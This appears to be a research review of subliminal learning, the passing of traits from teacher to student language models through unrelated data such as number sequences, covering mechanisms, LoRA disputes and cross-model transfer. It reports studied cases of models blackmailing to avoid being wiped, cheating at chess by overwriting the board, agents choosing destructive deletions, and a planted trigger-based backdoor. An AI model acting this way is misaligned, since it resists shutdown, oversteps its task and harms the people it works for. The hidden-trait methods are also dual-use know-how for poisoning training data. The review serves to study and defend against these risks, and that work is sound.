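To find out why subliminal learning fails between models, Blank and colleagues extracted vectors for ten traits (four animals and six emotions) from both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. They measured how well each model predicted text written under a trait, with and without its own vector for that trait. The vectors reliably helped each model predict its own text, including its number sequences, but OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's number sequences.

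They repeated the test with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Think, which share a base but had different later training. Each model's vectors helped it predict the other's numbers, though the benefit was smaller than for ordinary text. This suggests that separate fine-tuning need not break the link between models from the many companies that fine-tune the same Qwen release.

OLMo's vectors had no effect on how well it predicted Qwen's unfiltered text, where the traits were openly expressed. This doesn't fit so well with the idea that a cat vector combines a meaning common to all models with side effects specific to one, because the common meaning should have helped with that text. The vectors may work badly on any text from an unrelated model, in which case their failure on numbers is weak evidence about hidden signals in particular. Blank and colleagues ran a more direct test by training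 students on the other model's numbers, and none of three animal preferences transferred in either direction.

### Disagreements over the vector explanation

In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added a steering vector to the teacher in Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the students learned to imitate that vector at the same layer. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports a similar match in both direction and layer. But when Hadley and Gultepe instead gave the teacher its preference through a written instruction, as Blank and colleagues did, the students acquired the preference without any such vector.

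The results may conflict partly because the two papers measured different things. Hadley and Gultepe derived their cat vector by comparing the prompt "Tell me about cat" with the average for 55 animals. Blank and colleagues measured how the cat instruction changed activations on number prompts, and a student could imitate that change without moving along Hadley and Gultepe's vector. But this can't explain another of Hadley and Gultepe's results. They froze the student's weights and trained only an added vector on the instructed teacher's numbers. Training could have found any vector that lowered the error, yet the preference still didn't pass reliably. This may be because they added the vector at a single layer, whereas some of Blank and colleagues' successful interventions covered all layers, but neither paper tests this.

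The vector explanation and the shared-start calculation also do not fit together neatly. The evidence for the calculation is strongest in the digit-reading networks. Blank and colleagues trained only the constants that each layer of these networks adds to its activations, which is roughly equivalent to learning a vector. Accuracy stayed near 10%, so these networks must transfer the ability in some other way.

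In language models, Blank and colleagues got no transfer from plain gradient descent, the method the calculation assumes. They needed an adaptive method such as Adam, which rescales each weight's step separately and so keeps a few very large gradients from overwhelming the signal. That rescaling can also turn a positive inner product negative, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover Adam. Tang and colleagues got transfer with plain gradient descent by using a much higher learning rate, so Adam seems helpful but not essential. Researchers also dispute how far the effect depends on LoRA.

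### Coupled tokens and diverging predictions

An earlier theory located the signal in the model's vocabulary. A language model has tens of thousands of tokens but represents each position in a text with only a few thousand numbers, so it can't give every token an independent direction. Some tokens end up coupled, and raising the probability of one raises the other's. Zur, Loftus and colleagues, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, call this token entanglement and propose that it works in three steps:

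1. An instruction to love owls raises the probability of "owl" in the teacher.
2. Numbers coupled to "owl", such as "087", become more likely too and appear more often in the training data.
3. Training on those numbers raises the probability of "owl" in the student.

Zur and colleagues tested the last step without any training. When they told Qwen-2.5 7B Instruct to love the number 087, "owl", which had a probability of 1%, became one of the five most likely answers to a question about the model's favourite animal. With the number 23, the probability of "cat" rose from 1% to 90%. For most animals, the numbers coupled to the animal also appeared more often in data from a teacher that preferred it.

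To test whether these rare numbers carried the preference, Zur and colleagues had the teacher omit every token with a probability below 5%. The owl preference then passed in about 28% of cases instead of 60%, so rare tokens seem to matter but leave much of the effect unexplained. Blank and colleagues describe later work which found that the preference passes even when the coupled tokens are missing from the training data. They add that a student with a preference for cats never names the cat as its least favourite animal. If training had merely made the word "cat" more likely, the student should sometimes give that answer too.

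The researchers who removed the coupled tokens proposed that the signal lies instead in divergence tokens, which *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes as the rare positions at which teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. For example, an owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving one that both continue the list "412, 87, 903" might agree on nearly every digit and differ only at one position, where the owl-loving teacher favours a 5 and the cat-loving one an 8. Excluding such positions from training removes most of the transfer.

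This finding narrows down where the information is, but it doesn't explain why a 5 at that position should make a student prefer owls, or why teacher and student need the same base model. The shared-start calculation can explain both. A divergence token marks a place where the teacher's shift changed the output enough to alter the choice of token. If the student's output responds to weight changes in the same way as the teacher's, training on that token can adjust the same weights. On this reading, divergence tokens and steering vectors describe two parts of one process: the tokens are the evidence in the data, and the vectors describe the change in the student.

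### Accidental and shared associations

All these explanations depend on a link between a carrier and a trait, which can arise in two ways. Some links exist in ordinary text, so separately trained models can all learn them. Hadley and Gultepe give the example of a cat-loving model that writes more nines because people say cats have nine lives. Other links, such as one between "087" and owls, may be accidents of one network's random starting weights and training, so there would be no reason to expect them in another network.

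Hadley and Gultepe tested whether transfer depends on meaningful or accidental links by adding the same random noise to the weights of both teacher and student. They reasoned that noise should obscure meaningful links and create more accidental ones. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. This suggests that transfer depends on accidental links, although noise could have made transfer easier in some other way, and they tried only one version of the experiment.

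*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that preferences often spill over to similar traits, and that a related trait can gain more than the teacher's own. If accidental links were the only cause, a student that recovered the teacher's preference imperfectly should end up with an unrelated one. But the spillover doesn't require the numbers to carry any meaning. If training moves the student only roughly along the teacher's lion vector, and the network represents lions and tigers in similar ways, the student's preference for tigers will grow too.

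Shared associations behave differently. In experiments on pretrained models, Madl trained teachers to favour a single word, such as "seven", then trained students on the teachers' probabilities with that word left out. The students still came to favour the word, because the teachers had also raised the probabilities of related words such as "six" and "eight". When Madl edited the output layer to remove the overlap between "seven" and its neighbours, the student's probability for "seven" fell from about 0.5 to below 0.001.

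The effect was just as strong when the student came from RedPajama-INCITE-3B, which had its own random starting weights and its own training data. Separately trained models tend to group the same words together, so each can learn from the neighbouring words that the teacher makes more common. In Pythia-410M and a separately trained sibling, the lists of a word's 40 closest neighbours had an average overlap of 0.66, where 0 means no shared neighbours and 1 means identical lists. A reader who saw "six" and "eight" become more common could guess "seven", so this signal is less hidden than one in apparently random numbers. When Madl used number sequences as the carrier, the same mechanism had only a small effect.

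*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) likewise describes transfer as most consistent within one model but possible across models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. Broad prompts allow for more associations that many models share. The paper also covers logit-linear selection, which picks out existing examples that agree with a prompted teacher.

The theory therefore predicts that a signal will cross from one base model to another only if the link between carrier and trait exists in ordinary text, not just in one network's weights. For example, British spelling could pass on a preference for the United Kingdom to students with many different bases, but an accidental link between "087" and owls should affect only students that share the teacher's base. A preference that passed through numbers to many unrelated base models would count against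 the prediction, unless those numbers had an unnoticed connection with the trait in ordinary text.

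## Laboratory experiments with number sequences and other unrelated data

Most laboratory work on hidden signals uses some version of the owl experiment. Some of it tests the theory's prediction by using a student with a different base model from the teacher's.

### The owl experiment

The experiment begins with a standing instruction to the teacher, such as "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." The researchers then take four steps:

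1. They ask the teacher thousands of times to continue a short list of numbers, such as 192, 437, 362, 144, 711, with up to ten more.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining requests and answers, leaving out the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different phrasings and count how often it names the owl.

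A control student is trained the same way on numbers from a teacher that was not instructed to prefer an animal. Training on numbers can itself change a model's answers about animals, so researchers compare the two students to measure how much of the change comes from the teacher's preference.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiment with ten animals. Each teacher wrote 30,000 answers, and the students trained on 10,000 that had passed the filter. In Qwen2.5-7B, preferences for eagles, pandas and phoenixes transferred to the students. Students whose teachers preferred elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the controls did. Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals. The control student named Donald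 Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student whose teacher preferred Trump named him in about 78%.

Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a biased teacher's number sequences from the control's. It did barely better than chance, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The transfer of bias was weaker in Google's Gemma3-4B and nearly absent in Mistral's Ministral-8B. Teacher and student shared a base model in all of these tests, so a shared base doesn't guarantee transfer.

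The original study also tested student models whose base differed from the teacher's. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Owls* that the preference for owls did not pass between different bases in these tests, for example from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Feng and colleagues write more cautiously that transfer through numbers "largely" required a shared base, and they mention a follow-up study that found some transfer between Gemma and Qwen. Outsiders can't resolve this difference by repeating the GPT-4.1 tests, because OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service that the original study used.

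### The dispute over LoRA

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect depends on one training method, LoRA. They used it at many ranks to train Qwen and Gemma students on 10,000 number sequences from teachers built on the same base model. Transfer was weak at very low and very high ranks and strongest in between. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while one for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank. Full fine-tuning, which trains all of a model's weights, didn't transfer any of the preferences. If the researchers were right, developers who use full fine-tuning would have little to fear from hidden signals.

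Feng and colleagues traced half of this pattern, the weak transfer at low ranks, to the learning rate, which scales each training step. Nief and colleagues had used the same rate for every rank, but the way they scaled the LoRA update meant that lower ranks needed larger rates. Feng's team first reproduced the inverted U at the shared rate. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the weakness at low ranks disappeared, and transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. When trained on 25,800 sequences from a Qwen2.5-7B teacher that favoured cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time.

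A fully fine-tuned student named the teacher's favorite only 3% of the time on the same data, even at its best learning rate. The cause was too little data. With 500,000 different sequences, a fully fine-tuned student acquired the preference strongly, as did students at every LoRA rank tested. Training longer on a small dataset didn't have the same effect. After 40 passes over the same 10,000 sequences, high-rank students still had a weaker preference than students that had made two passes over 25,800.

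Feng and colleagues explain this by what is easiest for the student to learn. A student that can change all its weights can memorise a small set of number lists one by one, without learning what they have in common. With half a million lists, learning the common pattern is easier, and that pattern includes the effect of the teacher's preference for cats. A student limited to a rank-1 update can memorise so little that it learns the common pattern early.

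Their explanation implies that any other limit on the student's freedom should also strengthen transfer, and transfer did increase when they added a penalty that keeps weight changes small. This penalty is a standard way to prevent a model from fitting its data too closely. With 10,000 sequences, a rank-128 student almost never named the cat without the penalty, but did so about 80% of the time with it. A developer might well add such a penalty to prevent unwanted changes, but here it made one more likely.

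LoRA therefore amplifies the effect but isn't necessary for it. Tang and colleagues reached the same conclusion with Pythia-160M, where a preference passed to the student under full fine-tuning. The 87% is still a poor guide to practice, because Feng and colleagues picked the learning rate that gave the most transfer among students that still wrote coherent text. A developer would more likely pick the rate at which the student best predicts new examples like those in the training data. When Feng and colleagues chose rates that way, preferences for cats and dolphins still passed at low ranks, but preferences for owls and dogs hardly passed at any rank.

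The tuning also overturned some earlier negative results. Blank and colleagues had found that preferences for rabbits and frogs did not pass. Feng and colleagues found that both passed strongly at rank 1 with a suitable learning rate, as did a preference for kangaroos that the original study had reported as a failure. A preference for leopards still didn't pass reliably.

Nief and colleagues also found that a student's preference can depend on the model's default introduction, and the correction doesn't change this result. Qwen models receive an introduction that begins "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud", and the students saw it during training. One student of a teacher that favored wolves named the wolf in 50.4% of answers with the introduction and 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. Applying the LoRA changes only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect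 for cats and eagles. A company that builds a product on such a student and writes its own introduction might miss the preference, as might an auditor who tests the model without the default text.

### Weak transfer between different bases

Feng and colleagues also used their larger datasets to retest students whose base model differed from the teacher's. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same one million sequences, generated by a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the LoRA settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, compared with 0 of 1,000 answers before training.

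Each setting had only one training run, though two runs per student with different random seeds on 200,000 sequences showed the same gap. The Llama student was compared with the same model before training, rather than with a control trained on a neutral Qwen teacher's numbers. Such a control might also have named the cat more often than before training, in which case the teacher's preference would account for less than the full few percent.

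Tang and colleagues ran thousands of such tests with control students, on much smaller models. They used variants of Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B that differ in known ways, such as the random weights before pretraining or the order of the pretraining data. Most of the teacher-student pairs don't share a base in the usual sense, because even those with the same random initial weights went through different pretraining. They measured the probability that each student gave the teacher's animal, and counted the runs in which this probability was higher than in every control.

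| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different pretraining text | 37% | 2.1 |
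| OLMo, different initial weights, same pretraining text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The gains in the last column cover only the successful runs, so a typical run between different models gained less. But chance can't explain the successes. For Pythia pairs that differed in both respects, Tang and colleagues counted 5,010 runs above every control, while randomly relabelling the runs would produce more than 586 only one time in twenty. A few of these pairs had very large gains, up to 61 points. The strongest results in Pythia often came after long training that had also damaged the student's general language ability, which a developer would notice and avoid.

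Comparisons of this kind depend on knowing how the models differ. Tang and colleagues discovered that some published Pythia variants, which were supposed to have different initial weights, all had the same ones. They had to pretrain two new models to test the effect of different initial weights.

The drop from 35.3 points to 0.8 fits the theory that most of the signal depends on chance features of a single network. The remaining 0.8 points could come from associations that all models learn from ordinary text, or from a similarity between networks that the theory doesn't account for. The results for initial weights don't show which explanation is right. In Pythia, sharing initial weights was associated with larger gains, but in OLMo it made less difference than sharing the pretraining text.

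Tang and colleagues built artificial sequences that kept only the frequency of each number in the teacher's answers, drawing every number independently. In same-model tests, these sequences preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Much of the signal in Pythia is therefore that some numbers are more common than usual. A different model could also respond to that if it happened to associate the same numbers with the same animal.

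Some experiments that found no transfer between different base models may have missed a small effect. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data* (Feng, 2026) tracked one fully fine-tuned student through its training. The probability of the word "cat" rose from the start, but for about a thousand steps the student almost never gave it as an answer. The usual sampling method never picks words below a certain rank or probability, so a growing preference doesn't show up in the answers until it crosses that limit. A student with a different base model from its teacher may have acquired a preference that never reached that limit.

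A student model may also learn poorly from numbers regardless of its teacher. Nief and colleagues found no transfer even when the teacher and student were both based on Llama 3.1. The Llama student in Feng and colleagues' one-million-sequence test might therefore have done badly with a Llama teacher too, but they had no such pair for comparison. Tang and colleagues found that Pythia-160M at 85,000 steps of pretraining was a fairly effective teacher for later versions of itself but learned little from any of them.

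The evidence therefore suggests that traits transfer weakly between different base models, rather than not at all. Even weak transfer could matter if the trait were dangerous. A model that names the cat a few percent more often does no harm, but a coding model that inserted a security hole into 2% of its programs would be a serious problem. No number experiment has yet shown a dangerous habit transferring between different base models. The few percent in Llama also came from a million examples written by a model instructed to think constantly about cats. An ordinary training set mixes many sources, and an accidental flaw would usually have a weaker effect on each of them.

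### Random numbers without a teacher

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, ran the experiment without a teacher model. They drew numbers between 0 and 999 from a random number generator and used them as the answers to about 20,000 requests to continue a list. No model wrote these numbers, so they could not contain any trace of a model's preference.

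The researchers then estimated how much training on each number would push a small Llama model towards answering "elephant" instead of another animal. Like the single-step calculation, the estimate uses an inner product to compare the weight change that the number causes with the change that makes "elephant" more likely. Next, they trained a fresh copy of the model on the same lists but ignored the 27% of numbers with the strongest estimated push away from "elephant".

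The untrained Llama-3.2-1B named the elephant in 17% of its answers, and the new student did so in 80%. Ignoring the numbers that pushed hardest towards elephants reduced the rate almost to zero, while ignoring numbers at random left it at around 20%. The technique worked for nearly all of the 17 animals, although the rates for rarely chosen ones, such as snakes, rose only to 6–8%.

So the links between numbers and animals exist in the network before any teacher is involved. In the owl experiment, the teacher's preference makes some of the linked numbers more common. Long and Paulo got a similar result by leaving out the opposing numbers. They also found that the most effective numbers vary from model to model, even between models trained with the same recipe but a different seed or data order.

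This is good evidence that the links are mostly accidental features of one network, and it helps explain why a list that makes one model favour elephants has so little effect on another. Random omissions didn't change the model's favourite animal, so changing it would require someone to choose the numbers with a particular model in mind. To plant the same preference in many base models with one dataset, an attacker would need numbers that happen to work in all of them.

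### Students that acquire a neighbouring trait

Most of these experiments measure only the teacher's own trait, so they can miss larger effects on other traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* measured how much training raised the probability of every trait in the same category, across 30 conditions with 30 traits each, drawn from colours, cities and animals. In 678 of the 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. For example, when the teacher was told that its favourite colour was emerald, "green" gained more than "emerald".

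The winner usually came from the same group as the teacher's trait, such as the same colour family or region of the world. This pattern held when the data consisted of two-digit numbers, chemical symbols, random tokens, solutions to maths problems or Python code. It also held in five models from different families, including Llama-3.1-8B, in which Nief and colleagues had seen no transfer in sampled answers.

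These tests suggest how separate lineages could come to resemble each other, but they don't show that neighbouring traits cross between bases, because every student shared its teacher's base. The gains between groups of colours had a typical correlation of 0.59 across the five models, and those between groups of cities 0.72. If two developers each trained a model on the outputs of a teacher that shared its base, and both teachers had the same flaw, the two models might develop similar related flaws. An auditor who checked only for the original flaw could pass both models and miss the related ones.

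### Skills, backdoors and cheating

A one-line instruction can give a model a favourite animal. Dubiński and colleagues asked whether unrelated data can also carry traits that are harder to produce. They trained or steered Qwen teachers to have four such traits, then trained students built on the same base model on data with no visible connection to those traits.

| Trait | Carrier | Teacher | Student | For comparison |
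|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the outputs of a random network | Word lists and everyday answers | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.27 for a simple linear formula |
| Counting letters | Everyday answers | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% untrained |
| Answering in French after a female name | Number sequences | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0% after a male name |
| Cheating at chess | Number sequences | Nearly all games | 58.3% | 10.9% untrained |

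The first row gives the share of the variation in the correct outputs that the model's predictions explain, where 1 is perfect. The researchers made up this task so that it could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. A small network with random weights turns four whole numbers into four others, and the teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn the rule. The student's training data contained no digits, but the student still learned part of the rule. It also learned to answer with four numbers every time, which the untrained model did in 0.1% of cases. A steering vector trained directly on the task did as well as the student on familiar inputs but worse on new kinds, so the student had learned more than a single vector supplied.

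This result required training the student on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens. A student that trained only on the teacher's sampled text learned the format but none of the rule. The experiment is therefore closer to distillation within one company than to distillation between competitors.

The French habit is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. It passed through sampled numbers, but the student needed 4.5 million sequences, whereas 90,000 were enough with probabilities, and the rate peaked at 17%. Letter counting passed through sampled text with only 11,000 examples. The untrained model already had some skill at counting letters, so the student may have needed less information to improve.

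The chess experiment most resembles a real safety problem. The model played against a chess engine that it could beat only by tampering with the game, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. Dubiński and colleagues steered the teacher to do this, then trained students on 100,000 of its number sequences, again using the teacher's probabilities. All three students cheated far more often than the untrained model. Students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers cheated in at most 7.3% of games, so training on number sequences alone doesn't explain the increase.

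In all four successes, the teacher and student shared a base model. For letter counting, Dubiński and colleagues also trained a student with a different base, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, on the Qwen teacher's answers. It counted correctly 9.5% of the time, compared with 9.3% for a control trained on an ordinary Qwen model's answers. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%. With 3,300 test questions, a gain of two percentage points would probably have been detectable. But the student had only 11,000 examples, about a hundredth of the number of sequences that produced an effect of a few percent in Llama. The test rules out easy transfer between these two models but provides little evidence about what a much larger dataset would do.

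Feng and colleagues repeated the counting and French experiments on a single base model at different LoRA ranks. Fully fine-tuned students gained about half as much counting skill as the LoRA students and did not acquire the backdoor at any learning rate. The backdoor transferred best at ranks 3 to 8, whereas favourite animals had transferred best at rank 1. Feng and colleagues suspect that a conditional habit needs a few independent directions of change in the weights, while a favourite animal needs only one or two. Developers therefore can't treat any one rank as safe, because a rank that suppresses one trait may favour another.

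### Agents that delete files

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, studied agents' actions rather than models' answers. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by calling software tools. Theirs could delete files and accounts or use milder tools such as archiving. They fine-tuned a Llama-3.1-8B teacher on 150 tasks in which deletion was the right action. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for harmless tasks, such as listing records. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "remove" or "clean", and trained students on the rest.

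In ambiguous situations, such as those involving a suspicious file, a student with the same base model as its teacher chose a destructive action first in an average of 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. The rate varied widely between the three training seeds, which gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%.

Part of the increase was unrelated to deletion, since even a control teacher that had learned random harmless tasks produced a student with a rate of 16.4%. Both teachers wrote very short plans, and students that imitate such plans tend to act without first looking into the problem. When Dang and colleagues let the agents investigate first and ran their commands, the controls chose a destructive action first at nearly the same rate as the untrained model. The biased teacher's students still destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 11.2% for students of a teacher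 trained on the same tasks with reversible actions and 6.4% for the untrained model.

The plans were also less clearly unrelated to the trait than numbers are. In the three runs, the filter removed 84%, 39% and 68% of the biased teacher's plans but almost none of the controls'. This removed whole types of task from the students' data, and Dang and colleagues suspect that the gap itself could carry information about the teacher. A second model rejected only one of the 1,200 remaining plans it checked, but it checked them one at a time, so it could not have detected which plans were missing.

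They also trained a student with a different base, Qwen2.5-7B, on the Llama teacher's plans. Its destructive rate averaged 25.5%, up from 16.2%, with individual seeds at 35.4%, 3.6% and 37.4%. This rise of 9.3 points is smaller than the 15.2 points that random harmless tasks produced in Llama, so Qwen may have only learned to act too quickly. If the rise does reflect transfer between bases, it appears stronger than any that the number experiments found in large models. In a smaller test of only 20 shell-command tasks, the Qwen student's preference for one command rose from 0% to 45%. Neither test included a Qwen student trained on an unbiased Llama teacher's plans, the control needed to distinguish a bias toward deletion from a general tendency to act too quickly.

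## Tests in a developer's training pipeline: traits Gemini models inherit

Unlike the teachers in laboratory experiments, commercial models have odd habits that nobody planted. In June 2026, Josh Engels and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested whether such habits pass from teacher to student in Google's own training process. They published the results as an informal research update, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*

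### Why the team studied fine-tuning

To check whether reinforcement learning and other stages after SFT erase inherited habits, the same team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only SFT, then compared them with the released models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that the SFT-only and released models scored very similarly on tests covering ethical dilemmas, refusals of harmless requests, compliance with harmful ones and cheating on a programming task.

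The team doesn't extend this finding to other developers or to later Gemini models. One reader of the post asked how much pretraining alone contributes, which the comparison can't show because it includes no model without SFT. Another suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety may be weak, in which case a developer with a stronger method might remove more of the traits its models inherit.

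### Three unwanted traits

Engels and Nanda chose three traits that Gemini has after SFT and that the other models they compared it with lack or show less.

**Negative emotion** appears when a user keeps telling the model that it is wrong. A second model rates the emotion in each reply from 0 to 10, and the score is the average rating. The test comes from *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026), in which models attempted puzzles and questions and were told that every answer was wrong. A mild apology scores 1 or 2. A reply in which Gemini 2.5 Flash apologised for its "persistent and frankly astounding inability to solve this puzzle" scored 7. After eight turns, over 70% of conversations with Google's Gemma 27B had reached 5 or more, compared with under 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. The base models of Gemma, Qwen and Olmo expressed similar amounts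 of distress, but later training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other two, so the flaw looks specific to Google's models.

**Date doubt** means that the model's reasoning or answer expresses disbelief that the year is 2026. The team gave models 800 requests to summarise documents dated 2026 and counted how often they expressed this doubt. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* describes an earlier public case, in which Gemini 3 accused the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy of trickery before accepting the date. Gemini 3's pretraining data ended in 2024, and any model trained on old text has some reason to doubt a later date. A reader who commented on Google DeepMind's study found date doubt in two Gemma models, but not much more than in a Qwen model, so this trait may be less specific to Google.

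**Blackmail** is the share of runs in which the model blackmails someone in a contrived story. In one version, from Google DeepMind's *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware*, the model plays Alex, an AI that handles email at a fictional company. The emails reveal that Kyle, the chief technology officer, is having an affair and will wipe Alex within seven minutes. The chief executive is on a flight, nobody else can reach the server room, and the story leaves blackmail as the only way to stop Kyle.

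### Separating the base model, the prompts and the answers

Gemini 3 Flash has all three traits and Olmo 3 doesn't. The two models differ in their base model, the prompts in their fine-tuning data and the answers to those prompts, and any of these could be the cause.

Google DeepMind therefore drew 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and paired them with four different sets of answers. One set was the original answers, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written for Olmo 3. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Zhipu's GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the other three. The team then trained a fresh copy of Gemini 3 Flash's base model on each set.

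| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| Flash's base on Olmo prompts, with Gemini's answers or the original ones | Only the answers |
| Flash's base on Gemini's answers to Olmo prompts, or on Google's usual fine-tuning data | Mainly the prompts |
| Flash's base or Olmo's base, both on Olmo's own data | Mainly the base model |

Only the comparison of answers isolates the factor being tested. Google's usual fine-tuning data may contain answers very different from Gemini 3.1 Pro's, and Olmo 3 seems to have been trained on its full fine-tuning data rather than the 10,000 examples.

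### Which traits followed the teacher

Flash's base model showed blackmail and doubt about the date after training on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not after training on the original answers to the same prompts. The results for Kimi and GLM fit this pattern. Students tended to score higher on these traits when their teachers did.

The students doubted the date less often than their teachers did but blackmailed more often. A developer who tests only the teacher could therefore underestimate how strongly a flaw will appear in the student.

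The Flash student trained on Olmo's answers noticed the opportunity for blackmail only slightly less often than the other students, and it was the least likely to act on it after noticing. So being too weak to notice the opportunity probably doesn't fully explain why this student blackmailed less. It probably does explain why Olmo 3 itself doesn't blackmail, since Olmo 3's reasoning almost never mentions the possibility.

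Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team replaced Google's usual data with Olmo's prompts, and stayed at about the same level whichever teacher wrote the answers. The base model also seems to matter, because Flash's base expressed more negative emotion after training on Olmo's data than Olmo 3 did. The team suspects that Google's usual data either contain answers that teach frustration or don't teach the model how to respond to repeated criticism.

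Distress might still pass from teacher to student. Gemini's distress builds up over several rejections, and the teachers in this experiment answered each prompt only once, so their answers may have contained little of it.

### Dropping prompts and swapping answers

If date doubt comes from Gemini's answers, the obvious remedy is to delete the answers about dates. The team used a model to find the 734 prompts for which Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date, and the 540 for which either answer involved role-play. It then trained Flash's base on four versions of the data for each group. Date doubt responded to the date prompts in the same way that blackmail responded to the role-play prompts:

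| Answers to the selected prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Does the trait appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| None, prompts dropped | Olmo's | No |
| None, prompts dropped | Gemini's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |

Dropping the selected prompts from Gemini's data had almost no effect, but keeping the prompts and replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's removed the trait. Both changes remove the same Gemini answers, so the difference must come from the added Olmo answers.

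Suppose one of the 734 prompts asks how many days remain until a deadline, and Gemini's reasoning begins by questioning today's date. If the developer drops the prompt, the student has no example of how to handle such a question and must generalise from more than 9,000 other answers, all in Gemini's manner. The developer could instead keep the prompt and give the student an answer to imitate that simply counts the days. Engels and Nanda describe neighbouring behaviour as filling the gap that filtering leaves. They don't know whether this behaviour comes from milder examples that the filter missed or from something more general in Gemini's answers.

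Answer swapping needs a second teacher without the flaw. It worked here because Olmo's original answers passed on neither trait. If every available teacher's answers expressed doubt about the date, swapping them wouldn't remove the doubt. Each swap also adds the second teacher to the student's lineage, so the student may pick up that teacher's flaws while losing the first one's. A developer that repairs its data this way has a reason to choose a teacher its competitors don't use.

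### How much of the teacher's text is enough

The team also mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers at random. If a trait's score changed linearly with the share p of Gemini answers, it would be p · G + (1 − p) · O, where G is the score with only Gemini's answers and O the score with only Olmo's. For example, if G is 40% and O is zero, a mixture with one quarter Gemini answers would give a score of 10%.

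Date doubt stayed close to this line. Blackmail was noisier and seemed to need fewer Gemini answers than the formula predicts. In one run, blackmail increased even though the team used Gemini's answers for only 89 of the 10,000 prompts. All 89 came from WildGuardMix, a collection of safety-related requests, and each was refused either by Gemini or in Olmo's data. Nearly every group of prompts the team tried affected blackmail, but only the prompts about dates changed date doubt by more than their number would suggest.

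If a developer uses many teachers, reducing one teacher's share from half to a twentieth should greatly reduce a trait like doubting the date, but it might leave much of a tendency to blackmail in place.

Engels and Nanda think that Gemini blackmails because it is inclined to role-play, and that the student inherits this inclination. Earlier work by their team at Google DeepMind makes this plausible. The team found that Gemini acted unethically more often when its reasoning described a test scenario as a puzzle or a simulation, and less often when it described the scenario as a trap or a safety test, though they note that this is only a correlation. If the explanation is right, searching the training data for blackmail would be useless, because the relevant examples could be as innocent as a short story written in character. The blackmail score would also be a poor guide to what the model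 would do with a real company's email.

### Filtering the data of Olmo 3

The filters for dates and role-play were guesses about which examples mattered, and a better search might have found others. Rosser, Lee and colleagues, supervised by Engels and Nanda, tried several ways of searching Olmo 3's public data. They fine-tuned the mid-trained 7-billion-parameter model on 1% of the SFT data, about 25,000 examples, using LoRA at rank 64. They studied seven behaviors that were stronger after this training, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal, telling upset users "your feelings are valid", and refusing harmful requests.

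They used four methods to score how much each example was likely to contribute to each habit. One had a model read the examples, another used a classifier trained on activations, a third compared how fine-tuning had shifted the activations, and a fourth estimated each example's influence from the training gradients. They then removed the 10% or 25% of examples with the highest scores, retrained the model, and compared it with one trained after the same number of examples had been removed at random.

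Refusal was the only habit that removing suspect training examples clearly reduced more than removing random ones. Only about 0.2% of the examples contain a phrase like "your feelings are valid", but the model used such phrases just as much after training without the most suspect 10%. Even removing all the bold markers from the training data didn't make the model use less bold text.

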